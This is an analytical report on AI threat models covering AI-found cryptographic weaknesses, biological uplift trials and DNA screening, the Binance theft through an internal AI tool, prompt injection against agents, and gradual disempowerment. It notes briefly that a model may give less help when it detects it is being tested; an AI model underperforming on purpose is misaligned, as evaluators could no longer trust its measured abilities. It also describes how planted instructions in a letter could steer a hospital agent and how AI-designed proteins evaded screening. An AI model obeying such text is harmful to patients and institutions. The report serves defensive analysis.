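Two days after the papers appeared, three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed separate discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American secrets, told operators of classified and military systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

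Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on December 5 that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They also said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They did not name the affected algorithms.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) inferred from the government's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are used across the internet, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects other clues, though none confirms this. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one such curve, P-256, was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which can mean something short of a practical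 attack. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories and calls the move a strategic priority rather than an emergency.

In a December 3 statement, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but it told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems. Soghoian points out that NIST's confidence seems to cover only the published lattice work, so readers can infer little from it about the private disclosures.

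Someone who confuses the two sets of findings might put off adopting lattice-based cryptography after hearing only that AI had found an attack on it. The review group warned against this because delay would prolong reliance on older systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. Delay is even more dangerous if the unpublished weaknesses are serious.

### Deadlines from 2027 to 2035

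The official timetable is based on the threat from quantum computers. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which sets deadlines for federal agencies. *Quantum Threat to Encryption is Now a Federal Procurement Issue*, a press release from the security company Qtonic Quantum, gives the deadlines as 2030 and 2031 for high-value and high-impact systems. NSA (2026) restated the rules for national security systems in October. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that government deadlines run as late as 2035.

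| Systems | Deadline as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New commercial national security systems | Able to support post-quantum algorithms from 2027 |
| Older national security systems that cannot support them | Phased out by 2030 |
| Federal high-value and high-impact systems | 2030 and 2031 |
| The latest government deadlines | 2035 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027, critical systems sooner |

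Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years later. NIST also intends to release a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms, according to Soghoian, so some of the government dates will probably move earlier. But the first rule requires only that a new system be *able* to support post-quantum algorithms, and such a system could keep using an older one.

Outside experts needed two weeks to assess the lattice results, and NIST responded three days after publication. It is harder to tell how long the response to the unpublished weaknesses took, because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the dates they discovered them. They say they told the government promptly, but the public warning may have come weeks or months later. Even so, both intervals are short compared with the three or four years that many agencies have to replace the cryptography they use.

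Much of the delay in replacing cryptographic algorithms comes from work that better mathematics does not shorten. An organization first has to find every place where it uses the old algorithms, including inside products it bought from others. In November, *Unraveling the Pentagon's quantum problem* (Williams, 2026) described defense agencies that had five years to comply and were starting by spreading awareness. The organization then has to test the replacements, which demand more of its equipment. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, and the extra size matters a lot on a small sensor, though little on a laptop.

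Some devices can't switch to new cryptography. Many of these have a hardware root of trust, a part in the chip that checks whether the device's software is genuine before running it. If its algorithm is permanent, no software update can replace it. NSA (2026) warns that such parts may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition" and that fixing them could mean buying new hardware. A power company that installed controllers with a 15-year life in 2025 might therefore have to either scrap them early or keep the old cryptography until 2040.

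A device that supports a new signature algorithm remains vulnerable until its operator turns off the old one, because an attacker who can forge old signatures can still use them. The operator can turn it off only once every legitimate supplier has switched. For key agreement, both ends of a connection have to support the new algorithm before it helps either of them.

Soghoian warns that rushed upgrades can also take down important systems, and fears one on the scale of the Y2K work but without the years of planning and testing. A hospital that loses its patient records in a botched upgrade suffers much the same harm as one whose records an attacker has locked.

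A threat model could reasonably hold cryptography fixed over the next few years for old industrial controllers, but not for web browsers, which update automatically. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says the December announcement had already prompted Google and Mozilla to move faster.

### Messages recorded before the switch

Someone who taps a connection today can store the encrypted messages and read them once they can break the cryptography. NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". A hospital that later adopts ML-KEM protects its new messages but not the copies already collected.

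Three periods determine how much is exposed. Let *S* be the number of years for which the data must stay secret, *M* the years until the organization switches, and *A* the years until an adversary can break the old cryptography. Messages sent *t* years from now are exposed if the organization has not yet switched and *t* + *S* is greater than *A*. Some future messages are therefore exposed whenever

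*M* + *S* > *A*

This is a version of a rule usually credited to the mathematician Michele Mosca. The table applies it to invented figures and counts only messages sent from now on.

| Data | Attack in 10 years, switch in 4 | Attack in 3 years, switch in 4 | Attack in 3 years, switch in 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details, secret for 1 year | None exposed | 2 years of messages | None exposed |
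| Medical records, secret for 25 years | 4 years of messages | 4 years of messages | 1 year of messages |

Switching in one year instead of four protects all the payment details but still leaves a year of medical records exposed. Medical records sent over the past decade may be exposed too, if somebody intercepted and kept them and they are still sensitive. Patients can't replace a diagnosis the way they can replace a stolen card number, so often nothing can be done to protect these records now. A threat model that assumes their protection won't improve is accurate, however quickly institutions adapt.

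This is why engineers have usually given key agreement priority over signatures. A forged signature works only if somebody accepts it after the attack becomes possible, so replacing signatures in time prevents nearly all the harm. Valsorda still puts key agreement first, but he thinks organizations can no longer put off replacing signatures. An attack that worked on ordinary computers would remove the years that people expected to have before large quantum computers arrived.

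### Whether to pause the research

According to the Reuters report, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. The agency is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users can do, and let the agency see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. It relied on two unnamed sources, and the NSA did not comment.

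OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such research proceeds, because code-breaking is a "huge national security issue". In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI put more weight on the benefits of the research, saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They do not announce a pause in the statement. They have restricted access to their findings, are not publishing their methods, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

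Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports telling governments and affected companies about a discovery first when it puts deployed systems at risk (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and because people trust cryptography only after experts have tried hard to break it. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on it.

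Soghoian agrees that a pause is unwise and doubts it would work. He is also wary of taking advice from the NSA, which benefits from weaknesses that others have not found. If the agency got a first look, it could warn defenders, but it could also exploit a weakness before they heard about it. He wants NIST to speak for the government and independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk.

However, it is hard to give useful advice while maintaining secrecy. Operators need to know which algorithms to replace first, but attackers can learn from the same advice where to look. Valsorda drew his conclusions about elliptic curves from the government's guidance on the day it came out.

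Much of the disagreement depends on whether a warning speeds up replacement and whether the companies can keep the weakness secret. Suppose defenders would finish replacing the old cryptography in four years even without a warning, and a hostile government would find the weakness by itself in three. The government would then have one year to exploit the systems that had not yet been replaced.

| What happens | Years in which attackers can exploit old systems |
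|---|---|
| Companies pause and never find the weakness | 1 |
| Companies find it, and the warning cuts replacement to 2 years | 0 |
| The same, but the finding leaks after 1 year | 1 |
| The finding leaks after 1 year, and replacement still takes 4 | 3 |

These figures are also invented, but they suggest the research is most valuable to organizations that can act on a warning. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their plans forward by years. An operator whose equipment needs new chips may be unable to do the same, and would bear most of the risk if the findings leaked.

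## Trials of biological uplift and the defenses outside the laboratory

To find out whether AI helps an untrained person make a virus, researchers have to put people in a laboratory and record what they achieve. These experiments, called uplift trials, are the most direct evidence of whether a model helps a novice, and several company thresholds depend on the answer. But a trial covers only the laboratory work, without any supplier, doctor or health agency trying to stop the participants.

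### How a trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds, randomly assign them to work with or without AI, and give everyone the same tasks. Because assignment is random, a large difference in success between the groups is probably due to the AI. Researchers can report the result as a ratio or a difference. If 5% succeed without AI and 10% with it, the uplift is twofold, or five percentage points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label for such studies because the word does not specify the design, the quantity being estimated or the direction of the effect.

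*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The research group Active Site gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone could use search engines, YouTube and online textbooks, and 77 of them could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

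The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus that is not known to cause disease, and measuring RNA. The middle three, the core tasks, together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a goal for each task but no teacher or written procedure.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% to succeed with AI and 12% without it. Because so few people completed the tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

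Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is fairly good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025.

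### Results that age quickly

The trial included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out. Newer models have since replaced all of them. METR, where one of the trial's leaders works, reports that four new frontier models appeared during the trial (METR, 2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check the faster computer-based tests that companies use for each release.

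That schedule works only if a company can correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards if the model runs on its own servers, but not if it is an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives a specific reason to expect newer models to help more. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the notebooks and AI conversations from the DNA-assembly task. In the original analysis, 56 people with AI had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task (21%), which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have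 been as high as 41%.

Wrong advice from the models therefore explains part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the trial is weaker evidence for a lasting skill barrier than it first appeared.

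In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, also at SecureBio, distinguish basic techniques, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, from diagnosing unfamiliar failures, which takes years to learn. They think biosecurity experts rely too much on attackers' inexperience. The Active Site trial partly supports this view, since more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor.

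Machines may also take over some of the hands-on work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals and dealt with breakdowns, and the demonstrations did not show that a novice could do dangerous work there. A trial in which everyone works by hand would not measure this help.

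AI already helps novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it across eight sets of tasks. Someone could therefore conclude that AI had removed the barrier for novices or that it had barely helped them, depending on whether they looked only at the computer tests or only at the laboratory trial.

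### What the laboratory leaves out

Participants in the Active Site trial worked in a fully equipped laboratory and chose their materials from a list. They did not have to find a supplier, pass a customer check or explain an order. Nobody was looking for suspicious purchases or unusual infections, and no health agency was ready to isolate patients or distribute a vaccine. The tasks were also separate, so nobody had to carry one project from beginning to end.

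These omissions make an attack look easier than it is, but other conditions made the participants' work harder. They could not email a friend, post a question on a forum or practice at home, and they had about 156 hours in total, while a determined attacker might have years and some training.

Leaving out defenses affects the estimated amount of added risk more than the ratio a trial reports. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of novices succeed in the laboratory without AI and 7% succeed with it, and that they also have to get the materials.

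| Situation | Success without AI | Success with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half can get the materials | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0 points |
| Screening lets only 10% get them | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.2 points |
| Screening lets 10% get them without AI and 30% with it | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.6 points |

A laboratory trial would measure an uplift of 1.4 times in all three cases. In the second case, better screening has cut the added risk by 80%. In the third, AI also helps people get past the screening, so the true uplift is 4.2 times. A trial that gives participants the materials would miss most of that uplift.

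Forecasters also expect risk to rise less than laboratory success. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The forecast makes sense if people face other obstacles, or if much of the risk comes from experts and accidents, which a trial of novices does not cover.

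### Too little evidence for a numerical threshold

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their expected-harm method to biology and concluded that the evidence was too sparse to set a number. For hacking, they could compare their guesses with surveys of victims and tests on simulated networks. Sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare for analysts to observe the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm. Experts can estimate all three, but nobody can check the estimates against past attacks.

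Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. AI has helped most with planning, where the main barrier is information. Several later stages have depended on physical work and practical skill. An attack must succeed at every stage, so a low chance of success at any of these keeps the overall chance low. Anterola and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on this protection. Some stages can be completed in more than one way, which raises the chance of success, and design software and automated laboratories are weakening the physical barriers. They call the protection "a monitored, time-limited assumption rather than a standing fact".

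They do describe the threshold they would like to set. Experts would estimate AI's effect at each stage, and a computer would combine their estimates thousands of times to reflect the uncertainty. A model might cross the threshold if it doubled the chance of a successful attack at the 90th percentile of the results and most of the increase came from the physical stages. Nobody has yet collected the expert estimates this would need for those stages.

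In trials with experts, AI help has nearly doubled scores on a narrower measure, written laboratory procedures. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 multiplied experts' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97. It judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance. A model may also give less help if it detects that it is being tested.

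### A control group without AI

A RAND-led paper defines human uplift studies as measuring AI's effects "relative to a status quo" (abstract published by Signature Science, 2026). In 2025 it was still reasonable to treat a world without AI as the status quo. Active Site blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on both the devices and the network, and only four of the 76 people in the control group reported occasionally using AI anyway. But no filter can remove AI-written text from ordinary websites. As AI is built into word processors, search engines and laboratory software, control groups will resemble people outside the trial less and less, much as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 has become artificial.

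Researchers could instead let the control group use whatever AI most people already have. Like the moving baselines in company policies, this comparison would be closer to an attacker's real alternatives, but the trial would measure only what the newest model adds. Researchers also could not compare the result directly with Active Site's.

The change would also make trials much larger. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of people each group needs is roughly

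*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' success rates. Suppose that 6% succeed without AI, 9% with everyday AI and 15% with a new model. Comparing the new model with no AI takes about 180 people per group, and comparing it with everyday AI takes about 460. Active Site had fewer than 80 per group.

A trial with all three groups would show both the total effect of AI and the newest model's share of it. METR says most costs are fixed, so adding a model for existing participants is cheap. A new group, however, still needs enough people to give a clear result. Including a smaller group without AI in every trial would at least let researchers track the total effect from year to year.

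### A flaw in DNA screening and its repair

Many researchers order custom DNA from companies, and some of these companies check whether an order matches a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Screening software traditionally compares an order with known sequences. AI can now design proteins that have different sequences from the natural ones but may work the same way.

In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and other organizations reported in *Science* that attackers could use AI design tools to evade screening. The team used such tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening programs. The programs recognized nearly all the natural versions but missed many altered ones, and the weakest caught less than a quarter. The team warned the developers privately, as security researchers do with software flaws, and helped them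 fix the programs. After about ten months, the repaired programs caught on average about 97% of the altered versions most likely to still function.

The percentages before and after the repair cover different sets of sequences, so the improvement was smaller than the difference between them. The team also worked only on computers, and nobody knows how many of the altered proteins would have been harmful. Even so, a risk estimate based on the old software would now be too high for companies that installed the repair. Assuming perfect screening would have made the estimate too low all along. The repair was fast because a few developers could improve screening at many companies at once.

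Attackers' tools keep improving too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents beat the typical expert on tests that included evading screening. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind method for putting a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins so that suppliers could recognize them. The method is only a proof of concept, and it would not detect designs from tools that leave out the mark.

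### Screening becomes a requirement for some buyers

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that makes DNA screening a condition of federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded life scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify customers and check every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that NIST has tested. New benchtop machines, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory, must refuse jobs that the software has not approved. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

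Privately funded buyers are exempt, although bills in both houses of Congress could be combined to cover them. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, includes several experts' reservations. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy does not cover machines already in use, and that people can modify pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University said it was uncertain whether NIST would get the money for its new duties.

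Britain also plans tighter controls, according to Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses similar efforts in the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers.

Sentinel Bio, which helped fund the Active Site trial, sets out its goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80% of providers to screen orders and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screen and 90% of those do it well, 28% of providers would still miss a dangerous order. Sentinel Bio therefore also aims to keep malicious buyers from learning which providers those are.

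### Defenses after an attack begins

Screening can prevent an attack, but other measures would limit the harm if one succeeded. Health agencies would have to notice an unfamiliar disease early. Filters, ultraviolet lamps and respirators could slow its spread while companies produced drugs and vaccines. In the dispute over AI 2027, Buterin's estimate of an 18-fold reduction in transmission depended on cleaner air and rapid testing reaching nearly everyone.

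| Defense | In use in 2026 | Funded or required, but not fully in place | Proposed or experimental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order screening | Voluntary checks at many suppliers | Certified suppliers for federally funded US buyers | Coverage of all US buyers, marks on AI-designed proteins |
| Early detection | Hospital and sewage tests, mostly for known diseases | Philanthropic grants | Continuous monitoring for unfamiliar pathogens |
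| Air cleaning | Filters in some buildings | Philanthropic grants | Systems in most shared buildings |
| Protective equipment | Respirators in hospitals and some workplaces | Philanthropic grants | Enough for all essential workers |
| Drugs and vaccines | Products for some known diseases | Research on broader protection | Rapid protection against any new pathogen |

The newest large source of money is the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. According to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, the foundation is still finalizing more than $130 million in grants, so they do not protect anyone yet. Its biological priorities include detection, protective equipment, air cleaning and medical treatments. The total also covers cybersecurity, AI safety and young people's use of AI, and Zaremba does not say how much will go to biology.

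Public systems are further behind. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) examines how monitoring failed during Covid-19 and how the United States could build and pay for a system that is always ready. Defenses can also shrink. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which companies can redesign quickly for a new virus.

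### Whether thresholds should count future defenses

The case for leaving unfinished defenses out of a threat model is strongest when a single failure could kill millions. A hospital that discovers its backups don't work can fix them before the next attack, but a country might not get a second chance to build an early-warning system. An AI company can control its own safeguards, but it can't make sure a city installs air filters. METR advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good ones take months to build.

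But analysts who leave defenses out cannot compare what different ones would achieve. Gronvall calls screening necessary but only one of many measures, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's potential to improve biological defense deserves at least as much attention as the threat. Air filters would work no matter which AI model an attacker used. They would also reduce ordinary respiratory disease, so part of their value does not depend on any estimate of AI risk.

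A small calculation may help reconcile the two arguments. Suppose that expected harm is 100 without further action, that safeguards on a model would halve it, and that a planned defense would cut it by 80% but has a 60% chance of being ready in time.

| Measures | Expected harm | Expected harm if the defense is late |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards only | 50 | 50 |
| Planned defense only | 52 | 100 |
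| Both | 26 | 50 |

The safeguards and the planned defense look almost equally good on average, but relying on the defense alone is much worse if it is late. Having both is best, so the planned defense is worth funding but does not justify dropping the safeguards. A company deciding whether to release a model should therefore count only defenses that are already deployed and tested, while governments and funders should compare the defenses they could still build.

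The same rule should apply to barriers that already exist. A company that doesn't count on future air filters, but assumes that novices will keep failing in the laboratory, is still relying on a defense. The main evidence for this barrier comes from a trial in which 77 people used 2025 models.

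## Systems made more vulnerable by their own use of AI

Air filters and DNA screening would make the world safer than it is in a threat model based on today's defenses. But hospitals, companies and governments are building AI into their operations, which gives attackers new targets and makes more services depend on the same few systems. A threat model that leaves this out can underestimate the risk, as in the invented hospital example, where greater dependence on vulnerable software tripled the expected harm.

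### The theft from Binance

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume. The next day, Binance's *Security Incident Update* attributed the theft to a compromised engineer's laptop. On November 3, the company published a longer report, which traced the attack back to June and disclosed that one of Binance's own AI tools had contributed to it.

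Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that in June an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a malicious program while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance noticed the infection and replaced the computer, but by then the attackers had learned about the engineer's job and colleagues.

In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes several rounds of interviews with a nonexistent company, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a coding test containing malware, which Binance's security software missed. EconoTimes' *SEAL Dates Binance Intrusion to September, About Eight Weeks Before Breach* (2026) reports that the Security Alliance, a cryptocurrency security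 group, also dates the break-in to September. That fits Binance's account, because the June infection was on a different employee's device.

On October 20 the attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' computers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorizes transfers. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million units of the currency XRP from five internet-connected wallets. They then took $1.4 billion in bitcoin, and about 50 more transactions brought the total to $6.34 billion. Binance lost time working out how to revoke access during the theft. By November 3, Binance and other platforms had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

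The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed the theft on TraderTraitor, a hacking group backed by the North Korean state (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it. The attribution is plausible because the methods resemble those in dozens of earlier attacks by North Korean hackers, but the role of the AI tool does not depend on who the attackers were.

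### Whose AI was new

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the Binance hack was novel because of the victim's AI, not the attacker's. "None of it required a model," he says of the other steps in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Those steps included a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. He also calls the hack the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI.

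Binance's investigation found that the attackers used an internal AI tool, and the company has hired an outside firm to check its findings. The claim that nothing else was new is only Segal's interpretation. His company sells a system that detects suspicious activity on video calls, so he has a commercial interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, though less of one in his point about the AI tool.

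Attackers may use AI even in an attack that does not require it. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, also stressed that AI helps attackers, in a talk that Ingham (2026) covered in *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*. The South Korean lawyer 이 (2026), in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, thought it likely that the thieves had AI hacking tools, because they had broken into one of the world's leading exchanges. This was a guess based on the difficulty of the target, made the day before Binance described how much the thieves had achieved through ordinary deception.

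It is also unclear how much the internal tool helped the attackers. Binance's phrase, "compromised internal AI tooling", could mean they manipulated a model into misusing its access. It could also mean they opened a tool the engineer was already allowed to use, in which case older administration software might have worked as well.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the attackers had a 60% chance of reaching the wallets with the tool and a 30% chance without it. With $6.3 billion at stake, the tool doubled the expected loss from $1.9 billion to $3.8 billion, although the attackers' own abilities were the same. If they would usually have found another route, and so had a 55% chance without the tool, it added only about $0.3 billion to the expected loss.

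A standard capability test would probably miss this danger, because it measures how much a model helps someone who asks it to hack. The model behind Binance's tool might refuse every such request, or be too weak to help, and still be useful to thieves because of the systems Binance had connected it to. To find the danger, testers would have had to attack Binance's own network with the tool installed.

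None of this shows that AI made Binance less safe overall. The company says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026, and since the theft it has expanded its use of AI to spot unusual behavior. A simple precaution unrelated to AI might also have prevented the September break-in. Segal recommends running strangers' code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterward.

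### Agents that read other people's material

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it search files, send email or run programs. In Rescorla's description, the model chooses a tool, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. The user may never hear about the steps in between.

Suppose a hospital adopts an AI agent that reads referral letters, looks up patients' records and books appointments. A clerk used to read the letters and would have ignored any strange instructions in them. Now a stranger can write a letter that puts instructions directly into a system able to act on the hospital's behalf.

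Conventional booking software would store the letter as data and follow rules its programmers wrote, so its behavior would be largely predictable. A language model receives both the hospital's instructions and the letter as text. Its developers train it to recognize which text to obey, but the training is imperfect, and a model that behaves well in tests may react differently to an unfamiliar letter. Rescorla concludes that an AI system becomes untrustworthy whenever it takes in third-party material, and that nobody yet knows how to secure agents completely.

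A low failure rate gives limited protection, because an attacker can keep trying. If an agent resists 99.9% of malicious letters and an attacker sends a thousand, the chance that at least one works is about 63%, assuming the attempts are independent. The consequences of a successful letter depend on what the hospital lets the agent do.

| What the agent can do | What a successful malicious letter could cause |
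|---|---|
| Summarize the letter | A misleading summary |
| Also read patient records | A summary that mixes in another patient's details |
| Also send email | Disclosure of patients' records |
| Also change appointments and prescriptions | Delayed or wrong treatment |

이 makes a similar point about companies, where an error matters much more once an agent can operate the payment system. He adds that checking who has logged in is not enough, because the company gave the agent its account legitimately. The company also has to check whether the agent is using the account for its assigned job.

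Organizations can limit the damage by letting an agent read records but not change them, or draft messages but not send them. Rescorla describes the current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and restricting what it can do. But an agent that has to wait for a clerk's approval saves the hospital less time, so administrators have a reason to loosen the restrictions as models improve. If a new model fails a tenth as often, and the hospital responds by giving it powers that make each failure twenty times as harmful, expected harm doubles.

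Developers can test part of this exposure in a single model by measuring how often malicious text misleads it. They would find the new model ten times safer. But the hospital chooses the model's permissions, which more than cancel out this improvement, and may change them long after the test.

### Many hospitals with one system

A system can also become more dangerous when more organizations adopt it, even if no single copy becomes less reliable. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different booking system, and each system has a 1% chance of failing seriously in a given year. On average, one hospital a year has a failure, and its neighbors can take its patients. The chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in ten million.

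If all 100 hospitals instead rely on one AI model with the same 1% chance of failure, an average of one hospital a year still loses its bookings. But there is now a 1% chance each year that every hospital loses them at once, when no neighbor can help. An analyst who multiplies the average number of failures by the usual harm per failure would get the same estimate in both cases.

The harm also grows as people lose the ability to work without the system. In the first year after adoption, the clerks can go back to paper. Ten years later most of them will have left, and the hospital may have nobody who has ever scheduled an operating room by hand. A test of the model would give the same result in both years.

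### Gradual disempowerment

Clerks are also a check on the hospital that employs them, since they can object to an order, leak it or go on strike. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, builds a threat model from the loss of such checks. People influence large institutions directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because institutions cannot function without human work and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI replaces human work, the indirect influence disappears and the direct influence becomes easier to ignore, until people can no longer recover control.

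In this scenario, companies and governments adopt AI for ordinary reasons, and the danger comes from the world that results. The scenario doesn't require a sudden jump in capability or, unlike AI 2027, an AI that seeks power.

Companies pay people because they need their work, and they make what those people want to buy. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income and workers receive 60. After decades of automation, it produces 1,000 and workers receive 100. They are richer than before, but their share of income has fallen from 60% to 10%, so companies have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer afford what they need. If automated companies bid up the price of land and energy until workers' living costs tripled, workers' 100 units would buy only what 33 bought before.

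People will always have a comparative advantage in some work, as economists might point out, but that does not guarantee them a living wage. If a machine can do an hour of a clerk's work for 50 cents, no employer who doesn't care which one does the work will pay the clerk more than 50 cents an hour.

Culture has also depended on people to create ideas, choose among them and pass them on. An idea that badly harms its followers has tended to run out of people to spread it. AI systems can write, recommend and discuss ideas, and can act as companions, so ideas could increasingly spread because they hold attention or suit the systems that carry them. This is the weakest of the three arguments because human participation was never a very reliable safeguard. Destructive ideologies spread widely before AI systems could take part in culture.

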